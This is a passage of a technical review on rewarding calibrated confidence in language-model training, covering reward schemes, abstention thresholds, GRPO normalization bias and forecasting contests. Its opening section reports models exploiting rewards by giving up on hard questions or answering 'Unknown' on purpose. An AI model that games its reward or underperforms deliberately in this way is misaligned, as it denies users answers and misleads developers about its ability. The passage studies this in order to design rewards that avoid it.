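A scheme that rewards deliberate errors when the chance of being right is below some threshold may not produce them, since the model has to try them during training before the reward can reinforce them. Tan and colleagues trained the same small model under several schemes, and the table shows the resulting accuracy in percent. HotpotQA-Modified removes two source paragraphs at random from each question, so some questions lack information needed for the answer. DeepMath and BigMath are collections of math problems.

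| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 39.4 | 32.3 | 65.7 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 38.0 | 31.2 | 65.0 |
| Correctness and twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 65.1 |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 64.7 |
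| Correctness and rescaled log loss | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 40.6 | 31.4 | 65.4 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones when the Brier penalty was doubled. The full log loss reduced correct answers more at every difficulty level. This is expected, because it makes giving up worthwhile when the chance of answering correctly is below 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the doubled Brier penalty. On DeepMath, the model stopped answering correctly under both schemes. The combined reward and the rescaled log loss gave results close to those of training on correctness alone.

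The BigMath results fit the theory less well. The model solved only about a third of the hard problems, yet doubling the Brier penalty hardly lowered its accuracy. One possible reason is that its chance of success varied widely between problems, even though the average was 32%. If a model nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves the rest, it can give up on the rest and lose very few correct answers. Tan and colleagues leave it to later work to determine exactly when such failures occur.

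Selective failure is harder to notice than a collapse, because overall accuracy can rise during training if gains on easy questions outweigh losses on hard ones. Measuring accuracy separately by difficulty, as Tan and colleagues did, would reveal the problem.

### Progress on easy and hard questions

Even a safe scheme affects which questions a model learns to answer. Under the combined reward, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p². Raising p from 0.05 to 0.15 increases that reward by 0.0225 − 0.0025 = 0.02, while raising p from 0.85 to 0.95 increases it by 0.9025 − 0.7225 = 0.18. Both steps add ten correct answers per hundred questions, but the second raises the reward nine times as much. If the reward were for correctness alone, each step would raise it by 0.10.

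The reward for a small gain in accuracy is f(p) − g(p), which increases with p under any strictly proper scheme. A developer can reduce the relative difference between rewards at low and high p but can't remove it. If a right answer earns a bonus of 3 instead of 1 and the Brier term stays the same, the two steps earn 0.22 and 0.38, but calibration then makes up a smaller part of the total reward.

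One reason for this preference is that, if a model's confidence is calibrated, users can rely on an answer with p = 0.95 for many purposes and on an answer with p = 0.15 for almost none. But if a developer wants a model to make its first progress on unsolved problems, this reward gives very little credit for that progress.

There is no clear sign that this changed what the small models learned. Compared with correctness alone, the combined reward raised accuracy on the easy questions of HotpotQA-Modified by 0.4 percentage points and lowered it on the hard ones by 0.7. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small enough to be due to chance. On DeepMath, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points at every difficulty level.

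### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

The Brier score penalizes overstating a confidence as much as understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues constructed safe schemes that penalize the two errors differently. Their "Overconfidence-k" schemes have a weight function proportional to 1/(1 + kq), which is largest at low probabilities, so overstating is penalized less than understating. Their "Underconfidence-k" schemes do the reverse, with weights proportional to 1/(1 + k(1 − q)).

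The most cautious scheme, called the Brier–log hybrid, gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence instead of 70% lowers its expected reward under the hybrid by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. Under the combined reward, either misstatement lowers it by 0.040.

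The next table shows how these schemes score an answer given at 90% confidence and how much they reward the two steps in accuracy. The last column gives the small model's accuracy on DeepMath problems of medium difficulty.

| Scheme | Right at 90% | Wrong at 90% | From 0.05 to 0.15 | From 0.85 to 0.95 | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 39.4% |
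| Overconfidence-4 | 0.996 | −0.51 | 0.033 | 0.151 | 40.5% |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.990 | −0.81 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 38.0% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.973 | −1.16 | 0.014 | 0.214 | 36.1% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.900 | −1.40 | 0.011 | 0.235 | 22.6% |

Every scheme in the table except correctness-only has its optimum at the honest confidence, so a model that reached the optimum would be neither overconfident nor underconfident. The trained models did not reach it. Those trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence fell as the scheme moved towards the hybrid. Tan and colleagues found this trend with three small models from two companies, except for Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where the model often failed to write its answers in the required format.

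On DeepMath, the cautious schemes also had lower accuracy, especially the hybrid, although it is safe by the test above. The hybrid gives very little reward for early progress on hard problems, which might explain its lower accuracy. The pattern did not repeat on BigMath, where Underconfidence-4 had the highest accuracy of all, so it may be due more to these particular training runs than to the schemes.

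### Giving credit for silence

Near the end of training with exploitable rewards, the small model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues count this as a wrong answer. But if the paragraph that contains the answer is missing, many users would prefer "Unknown" to a guess. Whether the model should have tried to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

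Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, build this cost into the score. They choose a threshold t and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. A model that answers with a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering therefore raises the expected score only if p is above t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5, 3 points when t = 0.75, and 9 points when t = 0.9. Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0, in which a wrong answer loses nothing and a model should always guess.

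For example, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but accuracy counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects a developer's decisions. They added a simple safeguard to four leading models of late 2025, in which the model answers each question twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. The table shows the results without and with the safeguard on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The error rates are calculated from the two published scores.

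| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Score with t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

Given the same answers, a developer who looks at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, while one who uses the score with t = 0.5 would adopt it for all four.

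When Kalai and colleagues published these results in April 2026, few prominent benchmarks gave credit for declining to answer. They reviewed evaluations from popular leaderboards and found that the vast majority grade answers only as right or wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks graded this way. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but as a separate number, so readers must decide how to weigh it against accuracy. An exception is the net score, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and so sets t at 0.5 for every question.

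### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Any fixed threshold will be wrong for some uses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed stating the threshold in the prompt, and Kalai and colleagues develop this into what they call open-rubric evaluation. If the prompt states the penalty for an error, a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline otherwise. The four models they tested declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

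Smaller open models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average share of unanswered questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the wording, not the stakes, so a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model follows the rule.

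Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon trained one model to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. A lower threshold should lead to more answers, but the model answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 and only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply short, that version answered 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5% without the request.

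A developer can avoid these problems by getting a confidence from the model and applying the threshold outside it. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert the probability of a yes into a calibrated confidence, and kept only the answers above t. This left 46% of the answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At t = 0.5 the average score was 0.18, compared with 0.05 when the models chose whether to answer under the "I abstain" instruction. At 0.75 there was no clear difference.

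The method depends on good calibration for the questions being asked. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, PopQA, at t = 0.75, the result was worse than never answering.

### From many thresholds to one reward

If users will apply their own thresholds to a stated confidence, a developer can reward the model for how well it would serve all of them. Suppose a user with threshold t sees the answer only if the stated confidence q is above t. The developer adds up the scores over all thresholds, with a weight v(t) for each:

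Reward for a right answer = ∫ v(t) dt, over all t from 0 to q

Reward for a wrong answer = −∫ v(t) × t/(1 − t) dt, over all t from 0 to q

The model does best by reporting its honest confidence, because the answer is then shown to exactly those users who benefit from it on average. As before, the proper rule is a sum of yes-or-no decisions, here with v(t) = (1 − t)w(t), where w(t) is the weight function.

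The combined reward is one of these sums, with v(t) = 2(1 − t). A right answer earns 2q − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer earns −q². The untrained model's average combined reward on HotpotQA was −0.13, so across users with these thresholds and weights, acting on the model's stated confidences would have been worse than having no answers at all.

Log loss corresponds to v(t) = 1/t, which gives infinite total weight to thresholds near zero, so the sum for a right answer is infinite and no finite bonus for correctness can replace it. This also explains why a reward that combines correctness with log loss fails on hard questions.

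The effect of giving every threshold the same weight depends on how the developer writes the score. With v(t) = 1, a right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q), which is the cautious Brier–log hybrid. Kalai and colleagues also use a version that gives 1 for a right answer, t for silence and 0 for a wrong answer, which leads to the same decisions at any single threshold. Averaging this second version with equal weights, however, gives half the combined reward, plus a constant. The first version puts much more emphasis on users who need near-certainty, because its penalty for a wrong answer, −t/(1 − t), grows without limit as t approaches 1.

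A developer can also choose the weights to suit a particular use. If a medical service shows answers only when the confidence is above 90%, the developer could give weight only to thresholds above 0.9. The reward would still be proper, but the model would earn the same for a confidence of 20% as for 80%, and it would earn nothing extra for raising the chance of a right answer from 0.2 to 0.8.

Tan and colleagues prove that every safe scheme is a weighted sum of this kind, plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers. In the medical example, a bonus for every right answer would restore the reward for progress below 90%. The bonus acts like extra weight on the threshold t = 0, where training on correctness alone puts all the weight. That threshold represents a user who wants the model's best guess, however doubtful it is.

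## How the training algorithm can change what a proper score rewards

The previous section compared reward schemes by their expected reward. This comparison predicts what a model learns only if training raises that reward. A training program cannot compute the expected reward because nobody knows the true probabilities. It samples some responses, scores them against known outcomes, and uses the scores to estimate how to adjust the model's parameters. A proper score keeps its incentive for honest forecasts if these estimates point in the right direction on average. But if the program rescales the scores during this process, training can favour a different forecast under the same scoring rule.

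### GRPO step by step

GRPO, the method behind many of the experiments so far, rescales scores in its standard form. For a yes-or-no event it works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question, each with a forecast.
2. A program scores every forecast against the same outcome.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's scores, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
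5. Training makes responses with a positive result more frequent and those with a negative result rarer, in proportion to the result.

The result of step 4 is called the advantage. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and four responses forecast 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The reward is minus the Brier score. The last two columns show the advantage averaged over both outcomes, with yes weighted at 70% and no at 30%.

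| Forecast | Reward if yes | Reward if no | Average advantage, no division | Average advantage, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | 0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.025 | 0.38 |

Training favours the honest forecast most if the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation. Dividing them makes training slightly discourage the honest forecast and favour 0.9 most. The standard deviation is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so the division magnifies differences in reward about three times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't.

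### The tilted target

Let s₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens and s₀ the standard deviation if it does not. After the division, the average advantage of a forecast equals

(p ÷ s₁) × (reward if yes) + ((1 − p) ÷ s₀) × (reward if no)

minus a term that is the same for every forecast in the group. Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected reward for an event whose probability is not p but

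(p ÷ s₁) ÷ [p ÷ s₁ + (1 − p) ÷ s₀]

A strictly proper rule therefore favours this tilted probability. With a true probability of 70% and spreads of 0.1 for yes and 0.2 for no, the tilted probability is 7 ÷ (7 + 1.5), or about 82%. For the four forecasts in the table, it is 87%.

*AlphaBet* proves the formula for any number of outcomes, in the limit of large groups. It extends the analysis of yes-or-no events in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025). The effect is like weighting questions by their outcome, but the weights depend on the model's current forecasts and change during training. No fixed correction can therefore recover the honest probability.

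Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards are. The higher forecast is better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. For an event with a probability of 0.7, the higher forecast therefore has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whether the pair is 0.6 and 0.7 or 0.8 and 0.9. Training pushes the forecasts up until they reach the top of the scale.

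Larger groups behave in much the same way once their forecasts are close together. Near a forecast q, the reward changes at the rate (1 − q)w(q) after a yes and q × w(q) after a no, where w is the rule's weight function. The ratio of s₁ to s₀ is therefore about (1 − q) to q, which gives

target odds = true odds × odds of the current forecast

If all the forecasts are close to the honest 0.7, which is odds of 7:3, the target has odds of 49:9, or a probability of 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to 93%. The target matches the forecasts only when the true probability is 0.5. Replacing log loss with the Brier score or any other smooth proper rule does not help, because the weight function cancels out. When the forecasts are close together, the division makes every such rule behave much like the absolute error from the first section, which also rewards claims of certainty.

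### Simulated data and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on simulated data with known probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own random share of yes answers. A minimal model learned to choose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, with the log score as its reward.

The second test used Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. The model had to predict whether reducing a given gene's activity with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would have a strong effect on a cell. The data came from real laboratory experiments and were balanced so that half the answers were yes. The test questions covered genes that did not appear in training.

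They compared GRPO with the division, GRPO without it, and two other methods that do not divide, PPO and RLOO. PPO subtracts a separate model's prediction of the reward, and RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group.

| Method | ECE, simulated | ECE, genes | AUC, simulated | AUC, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
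| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

On the simulated data, standard GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy doesn't reveal this overconfidence, because here it is the share of questions where the forecast is on the right side of 0.5. The ECE does confirm it. About 24.9% of the forecasts were on the wrong side, so a model that is always 99% sure has an ECE of 0.249 − 0.01 = 0.239.

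The gene experiment makes standard GRPO look somewhat worse than it would in practice. For the three other methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the version of the model with the best reward on separate validation questions. For standard GRPO, they used the version from the same point in training, even though its validation reward had started falling early, to see where it would end up. A developer who watched the validation reward would have stopped sooner. The simulated data still leave little doubt about the cause, since removing one division lowered the ECE there by a factor of about 100.

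Bereket and Leskovec examined another common source of bias, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far one batch of responses can change the model. Even with a very tight limit, the ECE was 0.008 or less for every method that didn't use the division.

### A test on prediction-market questions

Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the log score. *AlphaBet* tests both the log and Brier rewards on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. The model searches a news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and gives probabilities for events from the prediction market Polymarket. Many of these events have more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier scores here are sums over all outcomes and range from 0 to 2.

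The four runs in the table differ only in the reward and the division. Each produced 3,188 test forecasts. Invalid forecasts, which contain no usable probabilities, receive the worst possible score.

| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log loss | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

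Removing the division improved the Brier score by about 0.09 under either reward, while switching between the rewards changed it by about 0.015. Invalid forecasts account for roughly half of the improvement under the Brier reward, since excluding them would give averages of about 0.71 with the division and 0.67 without it. They explain none of the improvement under the log reward, so the log-reward runs are cleaner evidence of the division's effect. The untrained model scored 0.731 in *AlphaBet*'s main results, so training with the log reward and the division seems to have been worse than no training.

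Leaving out the division also gave better results when the comparison was restricted to forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair. In that comparison, there was no significant difference in how often the outcome given the highest probability occurred (p = 0.10 and 0.11). By Murphy's decomposition, the division mainly worsened reliability, not resolution. The models still separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but the probabilities they stated were too extreme.

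The confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. Still, an unlucky run probably doesn't explain the overconfidence, because it appeared under both rewards, as it did in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. The theory also assumes that all responses in a group use the same evidence, whereas the model searched for articles separately for each of its 16 responses.

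### When the tilt goes the other way

*AlphaBet* proves that the division sharpens forecasts, making them overconfident, if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, as in the examples above. Otherwise it can flatten forecasts or move probability from one outcome to another.

A single invalid response can reverse the tilt. Suppose a fifth response joins the four forecasts from the first example, but it contains no readable probability and gets a reward of −1. If the event happens, the other four rewards are all close to zero, so this outlier raises the standard deviation from 0.057 to 0.373. If the event does not happen, the other rewards are already closer to −1, so the standard deviation rises only from 0.168 to 0.227. The target therefore falls from 87% to 59%, which is below the true 70%.

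With three outcomes, the target can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and every response gives each of them about a third, but the responses disagree mainly about A. Under the Brier score, the spread of scores is about twice as large when A happens, so the target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, with B ahead of A.

### When subtracting the mean does harm

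For ordinary scores, subtracting the group's mean reward does not change the direction of the average update. With eight responses, it shrinks the update to seven eighths of its size, because each response's own reward is included in the mean. This holds only if a response's reward does not depend on the other responses in its group.

Gao and colleagues studied rewards that depend on the other responses in the group. Such a reward can train a model to give each answer to a survey question as often as people do. The reward for a response is twice the share of people who gave that answer, minus the share of the other responses in the group that also give it. On average, the reward is higher when the squared distance between the model's proportions and people's is smaller, much like the sample-based Brier estimate used for continuous language models.

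In a group of two responses, the penalty for agreeing lowers both rewards equally, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. The training signal then depends only on how popular each answer is, which teaches the model to give the majority answer. In an experiment on opinion surveys, the squared distance from people's answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Gao and colleagues then credited each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, and the distance fell to 0.08.

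### A reward that looks improper

A training algorithm can also make a seemingly improper reward work. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability q it assigns to its answer. If the model writes q as text, its expected reward is p − q, where p is the chance that the answer is correct, so it does best by always claiming 0%.

The result is quite different if q is the probability with which the model samples the answer. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, set out the derivation and credit the observation to Anthony Maio, the developer of a small open decision model. Let qₐ be the model's probability of choosing option a, and let cₐ be 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise. The algorithm multiplies the reward for the sampled option by the slope of log qₐ with respect to the model's parameters. That slope is the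 slope of qₐ divided by qₐ, so the average update is

Σ qₐ(cₐ − qₐ) × (slope of log qₐ)

= Σ (cₐ − qₐ) × (slope of qₐ)

= −½ × slope of Σ (qₐ − cₐ)²

The last sum is the Brier score, so on average training follows half its gradient, in the direction that lowers the score.

For example, suppose option A is right 70% of the time, B is right the other 30%, and the model chooses A 60% of the time. Choosing A earns 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average and choosing B earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so training makes A more frequent. Once the model chooses A 70% of the time, both choices earn zero on average and the frequency stays there. If the reward were for correctness alone, A would earn more on average however often the model chose it, and the model would end up choosing A every time.

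The expected reward is highest at 60%, where it is 0.02, and is 0 at the honest 70%. Training still arrives at 70% because the update holds each reward fixed, even though the reward changes with q. An algorithm that included this change in its update would settle at 60%.

Antunes and colleagues do not use this reward. They know the right option for each training example, so they can lower the Brier score and log loss directly, without the noise of sampling. The sampled version is useful when a developer only learns whether the chosen option was right. For example, an office that sends a court document to the wrong department may not find out which department was right.

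### Smaller distortions

The second section explained how clipping changes the rule at the ends of the scale. A training program can also squeeze the whole scale, which changes what the model's numbers mean. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to rate solutions from 0 to 10. To avoid extreme penalties, the program converts a rating v to the probability 0.1 + 0.08v before it applies the log score. The best rating is then 7.5 for a solution with a 70% chance of being correct, and 10 for any chance of 90% or more. A user who reads 10 as certainty will be misled, but applying the same formula to the ratings recovers honest probabilities between 10% and 90%.

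If the penalty for invalid output is too small, a model can score better by breaking the format. Suppose the reward is minus the Brier score and the penalty for an unreadable forecast is 0.1. An honest forecast loses p(1 − p) on average, where p is the event's probability, so the model would do better by writing an unreadable one whenever p is between about 11% and 89%. For yes-or-no events, any penalty above 0.25 removes this incentive under the Brier score, and any penalty above 0.693 does so under log loss. Bereket and Leskovec gave unreadable output a reward of log 0.01, or about −4.6, the same as the worst reward for a valid forecast. *AlphaBet* adds a format penalty to the worst score and proves that this does not change the optimum if the best forecaster can also follow the format. The penalty can still affect how training proceeds, because it is included in the group's mean and standard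 deviation.

Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This does move the optimum. If the model writes only a forecast and the penalty has coefficient β, the best policy states each forecast with a probability proportional to

(reference model's probability of stating it) × exp(expected reward ÷ β)

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the reference model outputs 0.9 in 80% of its responses and 0.7 in the rest. An output of 0.9 has a Brier regret of 0.04. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.04, the trained model would output 0.9 about 60% of the time. This would fall to about 7% with β = 0.01 and almost never happen with β = 0.001. Under the Brier score, a coefficient of 0.001, which Bereket and Leskovec used with their log reward, would mainly preserve errors of up to about three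 percentage points. *AlphaBet* trained its model without this penalty.

### Is a single outcome too noisy?

An update can be right on average and still be too noisy to teach a model much. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has a better Brier score than a forecast of 0.8 by only 0.01 on average. The 0.8 forecast scores better by 0.05 when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and worse by 0.15 when it doesn't. The honest forecast's average lead would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 340 such events. Sampling more responses to each question does not reduce this noise, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

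In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to forecast a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding forecasts by the game's outcome failed. They blame the noise of single outcomes and the training updates, which corrupted the model's written reasoning.

They replaced the game's outcome in the reward with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation. They also stopped training the reasoning, either by having the model forecast without reasoning or by excluding the reasoning text from the update. When it forecast without reasoning, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

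If the past win rate is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 now scores better than 0.8 every time. But the model also learns to ignore whatever the win rate leaves out. Suppose teams in a certain situation win 70% of their games, but only 55% if their quarterback has just been injured. If the win rate ignores injuries, a forecast of 70% earns the best reward whether or not the quarterback is injured. Singh and colleagues' results are consistent with this limit, since a simple table of past results reached the same Brier score as the trained model. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes a similar trade-off between outcomes, which are noisy, and market prices, which can be biased.

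Several other studies have trained successfully on single outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier paper led by Turtel, used 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions, and training needed safeguards to keep it stable. The combined forecasts of seven trained models had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, significantly better than the scores of much larger models of the time. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, each category had about 500 questions, which was enough for the noise to average out. *AlphaBet*'s main model learned from only 1,028 events, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

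The football result may be different because all the plays in a game share one winner, so a large number of plays can contain few independent outcomes. Sharing outcomes is not always harmful. *AlphaBet* scores forecasts made on about four dates per event against the same result, and this worked better than using one date per event (0.626 against 0.668), but a football game has well over a hundred plays. The optimizer also matters, because dividing by the standard deviation can cause severe overconfidence even when there are plenty of outcomes. A failed run is therefore good evidence against using single outcomes only if it did not divide by the standard deviation.

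The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. The survey warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize what happened. *AlphaBet* includes the reasoning in the training update along with the forecast, and its forecasts improved. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one had a Brier score about 0.06 lower. The articles it found also lowered other models' scores, but only by 0.011 to 0.012. Better forecasts do not show that the written reasoning supports them, as Bereket and Leskovec caution about their own model. Singh and colleagues report that when they excluded the reasoning from the update, the model's forecasts still followed from its reasoning.

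Past win rates are a practical reward for football because similar situations occur in many games. Elections and ceasefires have few comparable cases, so a developer may have to use single outcomes and average out their noise over many different questions.

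## When a proper scoring rule does and does not reward honesty

The first section's proof that honesty minimizes the expected Brier score compares different reports q while holding the probability p fixed. It also assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score and nothing else. Honesty is therefore the best policy only if several conditions hold:

1. The forecaster gains nothing from the report except the score.
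2. The forecaster values the score linearly, so that two points are worth twice as much as one.
3. The forecaster cares about the score itself, not about beating others.
4. The forecast does not affect the event.
5. Whether a forecast gets a score does not depend on the forecast or the outcome.
6. The grader records the true outcome.

Earlier sections covered three other practices that remove the guarantee that an honest forecast earns the best expected score: weighting questions by their outcome, letting the model choose the answer whose correctness it forecasts, and normalizing rewards during training.

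### Other stakes in the report or the event

Suppose a broker receives a payment of minus the Brier score, plus a bonus of b × q because clients buy more when q is high. Her expected reward is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + bq

which is highest at q = p + b/2. With b = 0.2 and an honest belief of 60%, she does best by saying 70%. The exaggeration costs her 0.01 in expected score and earns her 0.02 in bonus.

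For any smooth proper rule, the shift is b ÷ w(q), where w is the weight function, so the bonus distorts reports least where w(q) is largest. Under log loss, the same bonus moves a belief of 60% to about 65% and a belief of 99% to 99.2%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 99% would report 100%.

Multiplying the score by k reduces the shift under the Brier score to b ÷ 2k, but the person who pays for the forecasts must then risk k times as much money. For a model that also chooses its answers, a larger Brier term can reward deliberate errors, as an earlier section showed. Subtracting the bonus would avoid both problems, but requires knowing how large it is.

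A forecaster's stake in the event can also affect the probability they report, as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) show in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. Suppose a homeowner is paid according to her score for forecasting a flood, and a flood would leave her so much poorer that a small payment would be worth twice as much to her. Her score after a flood then counts double, so she does best by reporting a 10% risk as 18%. Asking people with no stake avoids this, but they may know less about the event.

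### Risk attitudes and payment by lottery

According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Allan Murphy showed in 1970 that, for the Brier score and some specific utility functions, risk-averse forecasters report probabilities that are too even and risk-seeking ones report probabilities that are too sharp.

Suppose a forecaster receives $100 × [1 − (q − x)²]. The table gives the best report for three forecasters who value this payment differently.

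| Honest belief | Values its square root (risk-averse) | Values it linearly | Values its square (risk-seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 74% | 80% | 100% |

The risk-averse forecaster accepts a lower expected payment to make the two possible payments more equal. The risk-seeking forecaster's best report is 3p − 1, or 100% when p is two thirds or more.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can have this problem without being risk-seeking. If a developer squared the payment and used the result as a reward, the best report would also be 3p − 1, although the developer might think squaring a proper score is harmless.

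The standard remedy for people is to reward them with a lottery ticket that has a 1 − (q − x)² chance of winning a fixed prize. Because the only possible results are winning and not winning, a forecaster who prefers winning wants the highest overall chance of it. That chance is the expected score, so honesty is best whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk.

The lottery adds luck to the payments, so a good forecaster may win nothing. It also needs a bounded score, so log loss can be used only if it is clipped. It does not help with the homeowner, because the prize is still worth more to her after a flood.

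### A single prize for the best score

Many organizations rank forecasters by their scores and reward only the best. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it has a probability of 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.91 instead, she wins if the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

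Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed such contests in 2007 in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. In their model, according to Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters value both their score and a bonus for beating the other, and they typically report probabilities more extreme than their beliefs. Forecasters also report strategically in practice. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, said he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

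Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the organizer. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. But they add that better ways of combining forecasts usually beat the simple average and can use honest reports.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that the problem remains when a contest has many questions, even though luck then matters less, and that a strong forecaster may have the opposite incentive. In their example, each event has a probability of either 10% or 90%. One forecaster knows which, while the others know nothing and say 50%.

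If the informed forecaster gives 90% to the likelier outcome of each of ten events, she beats her one rival outright when at least eight go that way. If she says 70% instead, she needs only seven. With ties counted as half a win, this hedging raises her chance of winning from 95.9% to 99.3%. It worsens her expected score, but she is already so likely to win that reducing the risk of an upset matters more.

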